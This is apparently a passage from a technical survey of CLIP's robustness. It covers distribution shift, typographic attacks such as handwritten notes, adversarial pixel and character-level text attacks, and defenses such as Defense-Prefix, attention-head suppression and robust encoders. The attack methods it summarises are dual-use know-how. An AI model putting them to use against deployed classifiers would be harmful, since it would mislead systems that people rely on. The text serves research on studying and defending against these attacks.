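- ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches.
- ImageNet-R contains art and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes.
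- ImageNet-A contains natural photos that a ResNet-50 misclassified.
- ObjectNet shows objects against random backgrounds, rotated and from unusual viewpoints.

A model that does better on ImageNet usually does better on these sets too, so a high score on sketches may only mean that the model is good in general. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) corrects for this with a baseline curve β, fitted to standard models, that predicts accuracy on the shifted images from accuracy on ImageNet. The effective robustness of a classifier $f$ is the difference between its actual and its predicted accuracy:

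$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\big)$$

The same paper defines relative robustness as how much an intervention improves accuracy on shifted images, and argues that a useful intervention should raise both effective and relative robustness.

When CLIP appeared, its effective robustness was unusually high. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) report in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* that most models trained on ImageNet lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNet-V2, while OpenAI's CLIP models lose about 6. They tested five possible reasons for CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, the kinds of images in it, the use of language during training, the use of prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss.

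### Ruling out four causes

Earlier work had already dealt with size. Training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged.

To isolate the effect of language, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photos. They trained a CLIP model on the photos and this text, then trained a conventional classifier with the same type of image encoder on the same photos and their class labels. On most of the shifted sets, both kinds of model followed the same trend and were far less robust than OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's trained text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness. The contrastive loss didn't help either, since image-only networks trained with such losses on ImageNet showed little or no effective robustness.

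The kinds of images used in training did affect robustness. Fang and colleagues trained an image encoder without text on 15 million varied Flickr pictures, then fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on the 1.7 million whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. It reached 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets. A CLIP model trained on all 15 million pictures and captions reached 37.9% and 19.9%. Both had higher effective robustness than models trained on ImageNet. These results show that CLIP-like robustness doesn't require a text encoder, but both models are far less accurate than OpenAI's, so the results don't establish that the same explanation holds for training on 400 million pairs.

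### A hundred prompts and a random classifier

To test the remaining hypothesis, Fang and colleagues varied only the text given to a trained CLIP model. They used OpenAI's templates, bare class names, or class names surrounded by one to ten random words. The class names came from OpenAI's list, from the dictionary WordNet, or from both. They used 1 to 80 templates and up to four synonyms per class.

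In more than a hundred such experiments, the choice of prompt text substantially affected accuracy. Some prompts also increased effective robustness, but only by making the classifier much less accurate. On most of the shifted sets, the changes were similar to those from mixing CLIP's predictions with a random classifier's.

Random guessing can raise effective robustness because it is equally inaccurate on every test set. In an invented example, a classifier has 70% accuracy on ImageNet and 64% on a shifted set, where a baseline that follows a typical curve predicts 57.4%. One in five of the classifier's answers is then replaced with a random guess among 1,000 classes.

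| Classifier | ImageNet | Shifted set | Baseline prediction | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.0% | 64.0% | 57.4% | 6.6 points |
| One answer in five random | 56.0% | 51.2% | 42.4% | 8.9 points |

The second classifier has higher effective robustness even though it is worse overall, because its shifted accuracy fell by 12.8 points while the baseline fell by 15. A bad prompt also raises effective robustness if it causes similar errors on every test set. The measure is therefore useful only for comparing classifiers with about the same ImageNet accuracy.

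A good template can raise accuracy on shifted images without raising effective robustness. With the same invented baseline, a template that lifts ImageNet accuracy from 66% to 70% also lifts the predicted accuracy on the shifted set from 52.8% to 57.4%. Effective robustness rises only if the template improves accuracy on the shifted set by more than that. A smaller gain still helps someone classifying sketches, but it comes from a classifier that is better in general. OpenAI found that the templates written for ImageNet-R also raised accuracy on ordinary photos, which fits this pattern.

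Fang and colleagues saw the same result when they used templates during training. Replacing the Flickr text with sentences such as "A photo of a {label}" raised ImageNet accuracy from 31.5% to 50.5%, presumably because every sentence now named the right class. The models stayed on the same trend line, so their effective robustness did not improve.

*AspectCLIP* (2026) adds a training penalty meant to account for the many ways a caption can describe one image. It reports better results than earlier training methods on ImageNet-V2, Sketch and R, especially on V2. V2 is the most similar of the three to ImageNet itself, so some of that improvement may reflect higher accuracy on ordinary images.

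### Typographic attacks

In a typographic attack, the attacker places a written word in the picture, and the classifier picks the class the word names. The attack requires pen and paper but no knowledge of the network's gradients.

Goh (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, published the first well-known examples of this weakness in CLIP in March 2021. In some of OpenAI's demonstrations, described in The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*, CLIP classified an apple with a handwritten "iPod" note as an iPod and a dog as a pizza because the picture contained the word "pizza". Symbols could also mislead it, and several dollar signs made CLIP classify a poodle as a piggy bank. Noever and Noever (2021), in *Reading Isn't Believing*, gave more examples and concluded that CLIP tends to "read first, look later". These pictures were chosen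 to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how often such attacks succeed.

CLIP probably learned this behaviour from its training data. Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2025), in *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, point out that web captions often repeat words visible in the picture. An image vector that reflects those words helps CLIP find the right caption during training. In a zero-shot classifier, however, the note on the apple moves the image vector toward "a photo of an iPod", and CLIP cannot choose "an apple with a note on it" because the template produces no such caption.

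### A trained token before the class name

Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, kept the template and both encoders and trained a single new word vector. It goes directly before the class name, as in "a photo of a [DP] dog", where [DP] stands for the trained vector. Training works as follows:

1. Print a wrong class name on each training image and keep the unaltered image as well.
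2. Choose one of 81 hand-written prompts at random and encode the sentences for all classes with and without the prefix.
3. Classify the attacked image with the prefixed sentences and compute the cross-entropy. This is the defense loss.
4. Classify the unaltered image with both sets of sentences and measure how far the two sets of probabilities differ. This is the identity loss, which keeps the prefix from changing what the class names mean.
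5. Adjust the vector to lower the defense loss plus three times the identity loss.

The images came from 100 ImageNet classes, but the finished vector works with any class name. It also leaves stored image vectors valid.

Azuma and Matsui compared the prefix with two defenses that change the model. One applies a learned linear transformation to the output of both encoders. The other, PAINT, fine-tunes the image encoder on attacked images and then takes a weighted average of the old and new weights. The table shows average accuracy with ViT-B/32 on ten ordinary datasets, on the same datasets with a wrong class name printed on each image, and on three sets of real photos with written labels.

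| Classifier | Unaltered | Printed words | Real photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written template | 61.55% | 34.59% | 46.82% |
| Linear transformation | 49.50% | 37.44% | 63.61% |
| PAINT | 59.63% | 49.93% | 55.00% |
| Template with Defense-Prefix | 60.91% | 44.20% | 64.52% |

The prefix lowered accuracy by 0.6 points on unaltered images and raised it by 9.6 points on printed words and 17.7 on real photos. PAINT did better than the prefix on printed words, which resemble PAINT's training images, and worse on real photos.

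The average for real photos somewhat overstates the prefix's benefit, because it gives equal weight to datasets of 171, 110 and 1,000 images. The gain was largest, 28.7 points, on the 171-image set. On RTA-100, the 1,000-image set that Azuma and Matsui collected themselves, accuracy rose from 47.2% to 58.0%. Weighting every photo equally gives a gain of about 13 points. The small drop in accuracy on unaltered images is also an average, and accuracy on textures fell from 44.6% to 40.6%.

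The other tests show how much depends on the details:

- Moving the prefix to the end of the sentence reduced accuracy on real photos to 55.7%, while putting it at the beginning cost only 1.4 points.
- Three trained vectors in place of one reduced accuracy on real photos to 48.1% and on unaltered images to 47.3%.
- Without the identity loss, accuracy on unaltered images fell to 55.4%.
- With only the identity loss, accuracy on real photos was 51.2%, 4.3 points above the plain template, although the prefix had never encountered an attacked image in training. Chance may explain part of this gain, since two of the three photo sets have fewer than 200 images.

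The prefix also worked in RegionCLIP, an object detector built on CLIP. On attacked images from the COCO dataset, the detection score rose from 25.0 to 41.0 when the detector received the correct boxes around the objects. When software had to find the boxes first, the score rose only from 11.0 to 14.4.

### How far the encoder determines the result

In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) tested 99 CLIP-type models on a larger set of attacks. Nine people photographed objects next to sticky notes, each with an unrelated handwritten word, producing 1,162 images with 660 kinds of objects and 206 words. Each photo has two altered copies, one with the word hidden by a patch in the note's colour and one with the handwriting replaced by the same word in digital type. The classifier chooses between the object's name and the written word, so random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

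Average accuracy was 26 points lower with the handwritten word than with the word hidden, and 36 points lower with the printed word. The models below all have a ViT-B/16 image encoder, but their training data differ.

| Training data | Word hidden | Handwritten word | Printed word |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 97.6% | 39.7% | 20.2% |
| LAION-2B | 98.7% | 69.2% | 52.3% |
| WebLI, with SigLIP's training loss | 99.2% | 81.4% | 75.5% |
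| CommonPool, filtered by caption text | 98.4% | 91.8% | 85.1% |

With OpenAI's encoder, the classifier chose the written word over the object in most of the photos. Every model used the same ensemble of 32 templates, so template wording can't explain the 52-point range in the third column. The encoders' training accounts for it, although the test doesn't separate the effect of SigLIP's loss from that of its data. Among the encoders trained on LAION-2B, accuracy was generally lower with smaller patches, falling from 74.7% with patches 32 pixels wide to around 62% for three of the four encoders with patches 14 pixels wide. Smaller patches may make letters easier to read, though these encoders also differ in overall size. Across all the models, Westerhoff and colleagues found no noticeable relation between model size and the loss of accuracy.

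A model can also resist the attack because it never learned to recognize written words. One ViT-B/32 trained on a small dataset scored 72.7% with the words hidden and 74.3% with them visible, but it recognized the objects so poorly that its resistance to the notes is not a reason to choose it.

Comparing single templates with ensembles across different papers may mislead, because the tests can differ in other ways. On RTA-100, OpenAI's ViT-B/32 scored 47.2% with the default template in Azuma and Matsui's test and 51.4% with the 32 templates in Westerhoff and colleagues' test. The second test had only two candidates per image and the first apparently had many more, which could account for the whole difference.

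### Suppressing the parts that read

Other defenses alter the image encoder while it runs and keep the text prompt unchanged. In a vision transformer, a class token collects information from patches of the image through units called attention heads, some of which mostly pick up written words. *Dyslexify* (2025) finds such heads and suppresses them without gradients or fine-tuning.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, instead look for the heads by training a small network that breaks each head's output into separate patterns. They then collect the images that activate each pattern. If those images have little in common except writing, the head probably detects text. A second score, which requires images with text inserted at a known position, measures how much the text area contributes to each pattern. The defense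 then makes the selected heads attend only to the class token, which cuts them off from the image squares.

The comparison of defenses used five encoders trained on LAION-2B, from ViT-B/16 to ViT-bigG/14. The last column is for ImageNet images to which an image-editing model had added misleading text.

| Defense | Unaltered ImageNet images | RTA-100 | Edited ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
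| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 70.1% |
| *Dyslexify* | 81.3% | 66.1% | 71.4% |
| Liu and colleagues, first score | 80.5% | 69.9% | 75.3% |
| Liu and colleagues, second score | 81.1% | 70.8% | 76.7% |

The ranking depends partly on how much data each method gets. *Dyslexify* reported 68.5% on RTA-100 with a larger data budget. Liu and colleagues also tried suppressing a head only when its output was unusually strong for an image. With heads chosen by the first score, this reduced the accuracy loss on unaltered images to about 0.2 points but lowered accuracy on RTA-100 to 67.7%.

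Defense-Prefix achieved more than half of the best method's gain on both attacked sets without changing the image vectors. The vector of an attacked photo must therefore still contain usable information about the object, which the classifier misses when it uses the plain template.

Combining the two approaches can improve accuracy, but the benefit varies. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) tests a method that suppresses text-related patterns in the encoder's last layer. On one small set of photos, accuracy was 54% without a defense, 79% with this method, 83% with Defense-Prefix and 88% with both. On RTA-100, the combination reached 73%, the same as Defense-Prefix alone.

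### Captions that mention the written word

At least two studies have tested different hand-written prompts against such attacks. In *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions*, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024) printed a random wrong class name on each of 500 ImageNet images. Their first set of captions had two sentences per image, "an image of {label}" and "an image of {typo}", where the typo is the printed word. The second set added "an image of {label} with a word {typo} written on top of it" and the corresponding sentence with the typo as the object. They report that the longer set improved classification by 30% with a base-size CLIP model and by 58% with a large one.

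The long sentences may work because both contain the printed word, so its effect on their scores largely cancels and the comparison between them depends mainly on the object. The correct long sentence also fits the whole picture better than "an image of {typo}" does. The result is good evidence that CLIP can tell an object from a label. But the defender has to know which word the attacker wrote, so the template can't be used as is against unknown attacks, and this classifier only had to decide between two classes.

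Qraitem and colleagues used software to supply the missing word. They used text recognition to read the writing in an image and a separate model to describe any logos, then added the results to the prompt. To find attacks that were harder to anticipate than a printed class name, they searched a web dataset for logos and for text that doesn't exactly match a class, such as "senors" for the class "senior". The descriptions reduced the attacks' success rate by up to 15%. Text remained the most effective kind of attack, and the descriptions helped least against logos without text. Like CoCoOp, this defense needs new prompts for every image, which adds computation.

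Chat models that accept images seem to resist misleading text better when asked to describe the picture than when given a general warning. Westerhoff and colleagues added "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks." to their question, and the models remained about as vulnerable as before. Cheng and colleagues asked the chat model LLaVA to describe the picture in detail before answering, which reduced the accuracy lost to the printed words from 42.3 points to 18.2.

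## Adversarial attacks on classifiers built from fixed templates

A standard CLIP encoder with a hand-written template loses almost all its accuracy when an attacker may change each colour value by at most 1/255 of its range. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models*, tested this on ten datasets with ten steps of white-box PGD and found that average accuracy fell from 59.60% to 2.29%.

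| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Pets | 87.44% | 1.04% |
| Caltech101 | 85.66% | 14.67% |
| Food101 | 83.88% | 0.70% |
| Flowers | 65.46% | 1.14% |
| ImageNet | 59.69% | 1.15% |
| SUN397 | 58.50% | 1.14% |
| Stanford Cars | 52.02% | 0.02% |
| EuroSAT | 42.59% | 0.03% |
| Textures | 40.64% | 2.98% |
| FGVC Aircraft | 20.10% | 0.00% |

EuroSAT has ten classes, so random guessing would get about 10% right. The attacked classifier gets 0.03% right because the attack moves nearly every image into a wrong class rather than just making the classifier unsure.

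High accuracy on clean images does not protect a classifier from attack. CLIP is about as accurate on Oxford Pets as on Caltech101, but after the attack it still classifies correctly only 1% of the pet images it had right before, compared with 17% for Caltech101. The margins between classes are probably larger on Caltech101, which contains objects as different as pianos and starfish, while the pets are all breeds of cat and dog. The difference nearly disappears at a larger perturbation budget of 4/255, where Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy of 0.6% on Caltech101 and at most 0.1% on eight other datasets.

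### Other encoders, attacks and images

Zhu and colleagues used ViT-B/32, and their results at 1/255 agree with those in the table on every shared dataset except ImageNet, where they report a clean accuracy of 62.1%, 2.4 points higher than in the table. A different template or list of class names could produce a gap of that size. Under attack, the two papers report nearly the same ImageNet accuracy, 1.1% in one and 1.15% in the other.

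Larger encoders are hardly more robust. At the same budget, Zhu and colleagues measured an accuracy under attack of 0.2% on ImageNet with ViT-B/16 and 2.5% with ViT-L/14. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) attacked ViT-L/14 and two larger models at 2/255, using the two PGD versions from AutoAttack. All three models fell from above 76% accuracy on ImageNet to 0.0%.

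PGD with the cross-entropy loss is evidently strong enough to test these classifiers, even though CLIP's scaled-up scores could leave it without a usable gradient. Across nine datasets with ViT-B/16, Zhu and colleagues measured 0.8% accuracy under PGD and 0.5% under AutoAttack. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which directly targets the gap between the true class's score and the highest score among the other classes, lowered accuracy slightly less than PGD on several datasets and left it at 20.9% on Caltech101.

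Attacks also work on unfamiliar images, though not equally well on all of them. In Zhu and colleagues' tests at 1/255, accuracy fell to 0.0% on ImageNet-A, 0.8% on ImageNet-V2 and 5.0% on ImageNet-Sketch. The model still correctly classified about one in eight of the sketches it had classified correctly before the attack, compared with one in 56 of the ordinary ImageNet photos. The template and the list of classes differ little between these sets, so the difference probably comes from the images.

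A standard encoder retains so little accuracy under attack that comparing prompt wordings on it can't show much, as expected from the margin argument. To see any effect of wording, researchers need an encoder that at least partly resists the attack.

### Six prompts against six attacks

The most detailed test of hand-written wording is in *One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness*, a 2024 conference paper by Li, Guan and colleagues. They distinguish between the inference prompt, which the user uses to build the classifier, and the attack prompt, which the attacker uses to compute the loss. The two can differ. For each pair, they ran 100 steps of PGD against the attack prompt's sentences, then classified the perturbed images with the inference prompt's sentences.

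The experiment used the same six prompts for attack and inference: the bare class name, three ordinary phrases, one string of four groups of random letters, and one string of four groups of random digits. The table gives accuracy under attack in percent, averaged over 11 datasets. Each row is an inference prompt and each column is an attack prompt.

| Classifier built from | Class name | "a photo of a" | "an image of a" | "this is a photo of a" | Letters | Digits |
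|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 9.97 | 10.47 | 10.53 | 10.62 | 12.18 | 11.25 |
| "a photo of a {class}" | 11.32 | 10.40 | 10.59 | 10.67 | 13.61 | 12.56 |
| "an image of a {class}" | 11.16 | 10.47 | 10.42 | 10.71 | 13.40 | 12.36 |
| "this is a photo of a {class}" | 11.45 | 10.55 | 10.70 | 10.61 | 13.81 | 12.61 |
| "nsek ljsd iofw enjk {class}" | 9.52 | 9.72 | 9.73 | 9.77 | 8.53 | 9.59 |
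| "9765 2346 1231 0897 {class}" | 9.89 | 10.16 | 10.16 | 10.23 | 11.07 | 9.40 |

The lowest number in each row is the classifier's worst case, which ranges from 8.53% for the random letters to 10.55% for "this is a photo of a {class}". In five of the six rows, the attack does the most damage when it uses the same prompt as inference. The exception is "this is a photo of a {class}", where attacking with "a photo of a {class}" does 0.06 points more damage.

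The grid describes a robust encoder attacked with a budget of 4/255, although Li and colleagues call the model "pre-trained CLIP", which could suggest a standard encoder. A standard ViT-B/32 averages about 2% accuracy at a budget of 1/255 and close to zero at 4/255, so it couldn't keep 10%. The paper's general set-up specifies an image encoder from TeCoA, a method that fine-tunes CLIP on attacked ImageNet pictures. With that encoder and one template, the paper's separate results for the same 11 datasets also average 10.40% at 4/255, compared with about 32% for the same kind of classifier at 1/255.

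### How much of the difference is robustness

Most of the two-point range around 10% comes from the random letters. The three ordinary phrases differ by only 0.15 points in their worst cases. Using any of them in place of the bare class name gains about half a point.

Even the result for random letters may be weak evidence about resistance to attack. Li and colleagues don't report clean accuracy for the six prompts, so lower clean accuracy could be the cause. With one ordinary template, the robust encoder's clean accuracy averages 32.2% over the 11 datasets, and about a third of the correctly classified images are still classified correctly under attack. If that proportion were the same with the random letters, a clean accuracy of 26.4% would fully explain their 8.53% accuracy under attack. Using four meaningless words as the prompt could plausibly lower clean accuracy by those six or so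 points.

The encoder's training also complicates these results. According to Abad Rocamora and colleagues, TeCoA trains the image encoder to match attacked pictures with sentences of the form "a photo of a {class}". Unlike the random strings, the three ordinary phrases resemble that sentence. An encoder trained with another sentence might do better with another wording. Li and colleagues also tested only one string of letters and one of digits, so their experiment doesn't show how much results vary between random strings.

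The choice of attack affects measured accuracy about as much as the prompt's wording does. On the same encoder with dataset-specific templates, accuracy was 10.34% under PGD and 8.55% under AutoAttack. Li and colleagues compared the six prompts only under PGD.

### General and dataset-specific templates

Naming the domain in a template usually raises clean accuracy, but Li and colleagues found no similar gain under attack. They tested the robust encoder at 4/255 with one template for every dataset and again with the usual dataset-specific templates. On the ten datasets other than ImageNet, average clean accuracy rose from 31.4% to 32.3%, while accuracy under attack went from 10.4% to 10.3%. Three of the ten use the default template in both tests. The other seven changed as follows:

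| Dataset | Clean, one template | Clean, specific template | Attacked, one template | Attacked, specific template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 23.7% | 26.3% | 10.4% | 11.6% |
| EuroSAT | 16.4% | 20.3% | 11.0% | 9.2% |
| Food101 | 20.3% | 21.7% | 3.1% | 3.2% |
| UCF101 | 35.4% | 36.2% | 5.8% | 6.2% |
| Oxford Pets | 60.9% | 61.5% | 14.6% | 14.3% |
| FGVC Aircraft | 6.5% | 7.0% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
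| Flowers | 31.4% | 30.5% | 9.2% | 8.8% |

On textures, replacing the general template with "{class} texture" raised accuracy both with and without an attack. The share of correctly classified images that remained correct under attack stayed at 44%, so the new template made the classifier more accurate but no harder to attack.

EuroSAT showed the opposite pattern. Its specific template, "a centered satellite photo of a {class}", raised clean accuracy by 3.9 points but lowered accuracy under attack by 1.8. The robust encoder is not far above chance on this dataset, which has ten classes. A classifier that gave every image the same label would score about 10%, and no attack could lower that. The general template may therefore have done better under attack because its classifier's predictions depend less on the image. Without EuroSAT, average accuracy under attack would have risen by about 0.1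 points instead of falling by about the same amount.

Both effects are tiny. The dataset-specific templates aren't a defense against attacks, but they are still the better choice for someone who uses a robust encoder, because they usually improve accuracy on unaltered images and lose almost no accuracy under attack.

### Does hiding the template protect the classifier?

In Li and colleagues' grid, an attacker who guesses an ordinary prompt does almost as well as one who knows the user's prompt. Against "a photo of a {class}", the matching attack leaves 10.40% accuracy, while attacks computed with "an image of a {class}" and "this is a photo of a {class}" leave 10.59% and 10.67%. Among these three phrases, a wrong guess never leaves accuracy more than 0.3 points higher than the matching attack does, and using only the class names leaves it less than one point higher. Li and colleagues conclude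 that an attacker needs access to the user's prompt to construct a strong attack, but their results support this only for an attacker who would otherwise use a strange prompt. An attack computed with random letters leaves 13.61% accuracy against "a photo of a {class}", but an attacker who doesn't know the template has no reason to try random letters.

As the geometry suggested, swapping "photo" for "image" gives nearly the same classifier, so a perturbation that fools one usually fools the other.

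A user could instead choose a secret string that nobody would guess. If the secret is Li and colleagues' string of random letters and the attacker tries the three ordinary phrases, the classifier keeps between 9.72% and 9.77% accuracy. With the random digits, it keeps between 10.16% and 10.23%. Both results are lower than the 10.40% it would keep with "a photo of a {class}" against an attacker who knew that template.

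Keeping the prompt secret helps more with the numeric prompts that Li and colleagues trained on attacked images. One set of these kept 24.8% accuracy when the attacker used the learned prompt itself and at least 35.3% when the attacker used one of the six prompts from the grid. This benefit disappears if the prompt leaks.

An attacker who doesn't know which template the classifier uses can also choose an objective that involves no text. The attacker could also compute the loss from several plausible templates at once, which adds almost no computation because the image encoder still runs once per step.

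### Perturbations that carry over to other models

Research on transferable attacks is stronger evidence against relying on keeping templates secret, because the attackers don't have the victim's image encoder either. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) uses a single CLIP model and written concepts to build perturbations against task-specific models, including some unrelated to CLIP. If a perturbation works on a different network, a few unknown words in a template are unlikely to stop it.

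Two earlier papers use CLIP to guide the training of a network that generates perturbations. *Prompt-Driven Contrastive Learning for Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2024) shows examples in which the perturbations fool unknown image classifiers and zero-shot CLIP with the template "a photo of a {class}". The examples include ordinary ImageNet pictures, sketches and art. The perturbation budget of 10/255 is much larger than those in the tests above, and selected examples don't measure how often the attack succeeds.

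*CLIP-Guided Generative Networks for Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2024) uses the default template to build attacks. The attacker picks a wrong class, encodes "a photo of a {class}", and gives the resulting vector to a generator that produces the perturbation. The perturbations contain visible patterns typical of that class, and they change when the text does. The paper suggests that the word "photo" may limit how well the attack transfers to stylized images, and proposes OpenAI's 80 hand-written templates or a learned prompt as alternatives. Hand-written templates could therefore make attacks more general, though the paper presents this as a possible improvement, not a result.

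None of these papers isolates the effect of a hidden template by keeping the encoder fixed and changing only the wording of the victim's prompt. Li and colleagues' grid is still the most direct evidence on this effect, but it covers only one robust encoder.

### Other templates from OpenAI's list

No published experiment seems to compare attacks on the average of OpenAI's 80 templates with attacks on a single template under the same conditions. In the closest test, *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) compares two adversarially fine-tuned encoders under 100 steps of PGD at 1/255, using each of 13 hand-written templates separately. One of them, "This is a photo of a {class}", was also the template used in training.

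The table shows results for four of the other templates, all in OpenAI's list, using an encoder from an earlier method called TGA-ZSR. The figures are averages over three datasets not used in the fine-tuning. The figures for "a sketch of a {class}" are derived from the paper's comparison with its own method.

| Template | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Share of correct answers that survive |
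|---|---|---|---|
| "a photo of my {class}" | 74.03% | 44.30% | 60% |
| "a tattoo of the {class}" | 75.80% | 45.57% | 60% |
| "a sketch of a {class}" | 77.69% | 46.35% | 60% |
| "a photo of a cool {class}" | 78.26% | 46.23% | 59% |

Across templates, clean accuracy varies by 4.2 points and accuracy under attack by 2.1, but the last column hardly changes. The better templates are more accurate under attack because they classify more clean images correctly. The encoder matters more than the template. With "a sketch of a {class}", the paper's own fine-tuning method reached 52.99% accuracy under attack, 6.64 points more than TGA-ZSR, while its clean accuracy was only 0.39 points higher.

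If averaging an ensemble of templates on a robust encoder raised clean accuracy by two points, and 60% of the correct answers still survived the attack, accuracy under attack would rise by 1.2 points. The gain could be larger if the templates' gradients with respect to the pixels partly cancelled, but very different templates had similar survival rates, so these results give no sign of large differences that an ensemble could exploit.

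Some indirect evidence suggests that template ensembles don't protect standard encoders from attack. Abad Rocamora and colleagues report a clean ImageNet accuracy of 76.4% for OpenAI's ViT-L/14, while Zhu and colleagues report 73.9% for the same size of encoder. The higher figure is closer to the 75.5% that Pratt and colleagues measured with OpenAI's 80 templates, so it probably comes from an ensemble. If so, the ensemble didn't make the classifier robust, because its accuracy under attack at 2/255 was 0.0%.

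### Richer descriptions in COLA

Zhu and colleagues' method, COLA, uses many descriptions of each class and reports large gains under attack without training anything. It classifies an image in four steps:

1. Make four altered copies of the image by cropping, flipping or resizing it, and encode all five versions.
2. Project the image vectors onto the 256 main directions of the text vectors.
3. Compare them with 50 sentences per class, of which one comes from the template and a language model writes the rest.
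4. For each class, find the cheapest way to match the set of image vectors to the set of sentence vectors, and choose the class with the lowest total cost.

The fourth step uses optimal transport, a mathematical method for moving one distribution onto another over the smallest total distance. The distance between an image vector and a sentence is one minus their cosine similarity. The step weights each image version and sentence according to how confident CLIP's predictions for it are.

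With a standard ViT-B/32 and an attack budget of 1/255, average accuracy under attack rose from 2.4% to 46.2% on nine datasets and from 1.1% to 50.0% on ImageNet. This gain should not be credited to the descriptions, because Zhu and colleagues did not test averaged descriptions with a single, unaltered image, which is the comparison a user of ordinary CLIP would need. They did vary the number of class descriptions while keeping the rest of the method, and the benefit levelled off at about 50. When they varied the number of image versions, it levelled off at about five.

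Altered copies of the image can produce much of COLA's gain by themselves. Zhu and colleagues also tested test-time transformation ensembling, an older defense that combines predictions for such copies. Under attack, it kept 67.6% accuracy on Caltech101, compared with 14.7% for plain CLIP and 75.3% for COLA. On Oxford Pets, it kept 50.3%, compared with 1.0% for plain CLIP and 77.2% for COLA. COLA's projection contributes less, adding at most a little over three points on ImageNet and its variants under PGD.

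The attack may also have been too weak. Cropping an image can disrupt a perturbation designed for the whole image. Zhu and colleagues describe COLA as receiving images that have already been attacked, so the attacker seems to have targeted plain CLIP rather than the complete method. An adaptive attacker would include the crops and the matching step in the loss.

COLA's results on EuroSAT support this doubt, because its accuracy under attack was 19.2% at a budget of 1/255 but 23.3% at 4/255. A larger budget allows every perturbation that the smaller one does, so an attack that finds the worst case can't do less damage with it. On the other eight datasets accuracy fell as expected, and the average at 4/255 was 24.6%. Zhu and colleagues ran AutoAttack with ViT-B/16, and it reduced COLA's average on the nine datasets only slightly, from 20.7% to 18.9%, but AutoAttack isn't an adaptive attack.

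COLA's results are thus compatible with descriptions that help somewhat, and with descriptions that do nothing against an attacker who takes them into account.

### Attacks on the text

The attacks described so far change only the image. Li and colleagues explicitly limit the attacker in this way, reasoning that users or developers write the prompts and attackers can't reach them. This is reasonable when the user encodes a fixed list of classes once and stores it, but less reasonable for a service where strangers supply the labels or search terms.

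Changing a class name moves that class's weight vector and can affect the prediction for every later image, whereas perturbing an image affects only one prediction. A template ensemble offers little protection, because the altered name goes into every template. A typing error in one of 80 templates has only a small effect on the average.

Text also has no equivalent of an invisible change in colour. Abad Rocamora and colleagues measure the size of a change by the Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. Changing a single character can alter the meaning, as from "bear" to "beer", so in some experiments they forbid changes that create new English words.

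The main test reverses the usual roles of text and image. The input is a short news text, and CLIP chooses among four topics, each represented by one picture. With ViT-L/14, changing a single character lowered accuracy from 74.4% to 44.7%, and four changes lowered it to almost zero. CLIP was also vulnerable when sorting film and restaurant reviews into positive and negative. On one set of film reviews, one change lowered accuracy from 71.2% to 6.8%, below the 50% that guessing would give.

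Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran a retrieval test that compares a written query with many images. This comes closer than their other tests to an attack on the class sentences of an image classifier, which they didn't try. The attacker altered the query to resemble an unrelated sentence, without creating new words. Plain ViT-L/14 ranked the right image first for 49.1% of the unaltered queries, 37.3% after one change and 30.7% after two. Class sentences are shorter than these queries and contain a single important word, so a typing error in the class name could well do more harm.

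### Training a robust text encoder

To make the text encoder more resistant, Abad Rocamora and colleagues fine-tune it with a method they call LEAF. It adapts an earlier method for image encoders. Write $g$ for the original text encoder, $g_\theta$ for the one in training, $t$ for a caption and $t'$ for an altered version. The training minimizes

$$\max_{t'} \lVert g(t) - g_\theta(t') \rVert^2$$

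averaged over the captions, where $t'$ may differ from $t$ by at most a fixed number of characters. The new encoder thus learns to give an altered caption the vector that the original encoder gives the unaltered one.

Searching every possible change would take too long, so LEAF approximates the most harmful one. It tries a space at each of 50 random positions and keeps the position where the loss rises most. It then tries 50 random characters there and keeps the most harmful one. This search was at least several times faster than the attack that the paper uses for evaluation, and led to similar robustness.

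The ban on new English words matters for image classification. Without it, the encoder must give "bear" and "beer" similar vectors, which brings different classes closer together. Abad Rocamora and colleagues checked this with "a photo of a {class}" for ten ImageNet classes and found that stronger training without the ban reduced the average distance between the class vectors. With a robust image encoder, clean accuracy on ImageNet was 74.7% before the text training, 65.5% after training without the ban and 72.6% after training with it.

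The finished encoders resist text attacks better but don't protect against image attacks. The table shows results for ViT-L/14, with a budget of 2/255 for images and one changed character for news texts.

| Image encoder | Text encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | News, clean | News, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 76.4% | 0.0% | 74.4% | 44.7% |
| Robust | Standard | 74.7% | 47.6% | 78.7% | 44.5% |
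| Standard | Robust | 73.4% | 0.0% | 73.9% | 60.1% |
| Robust | Robust | 72.6% | 46.0% | 78.0% | 63.2% |

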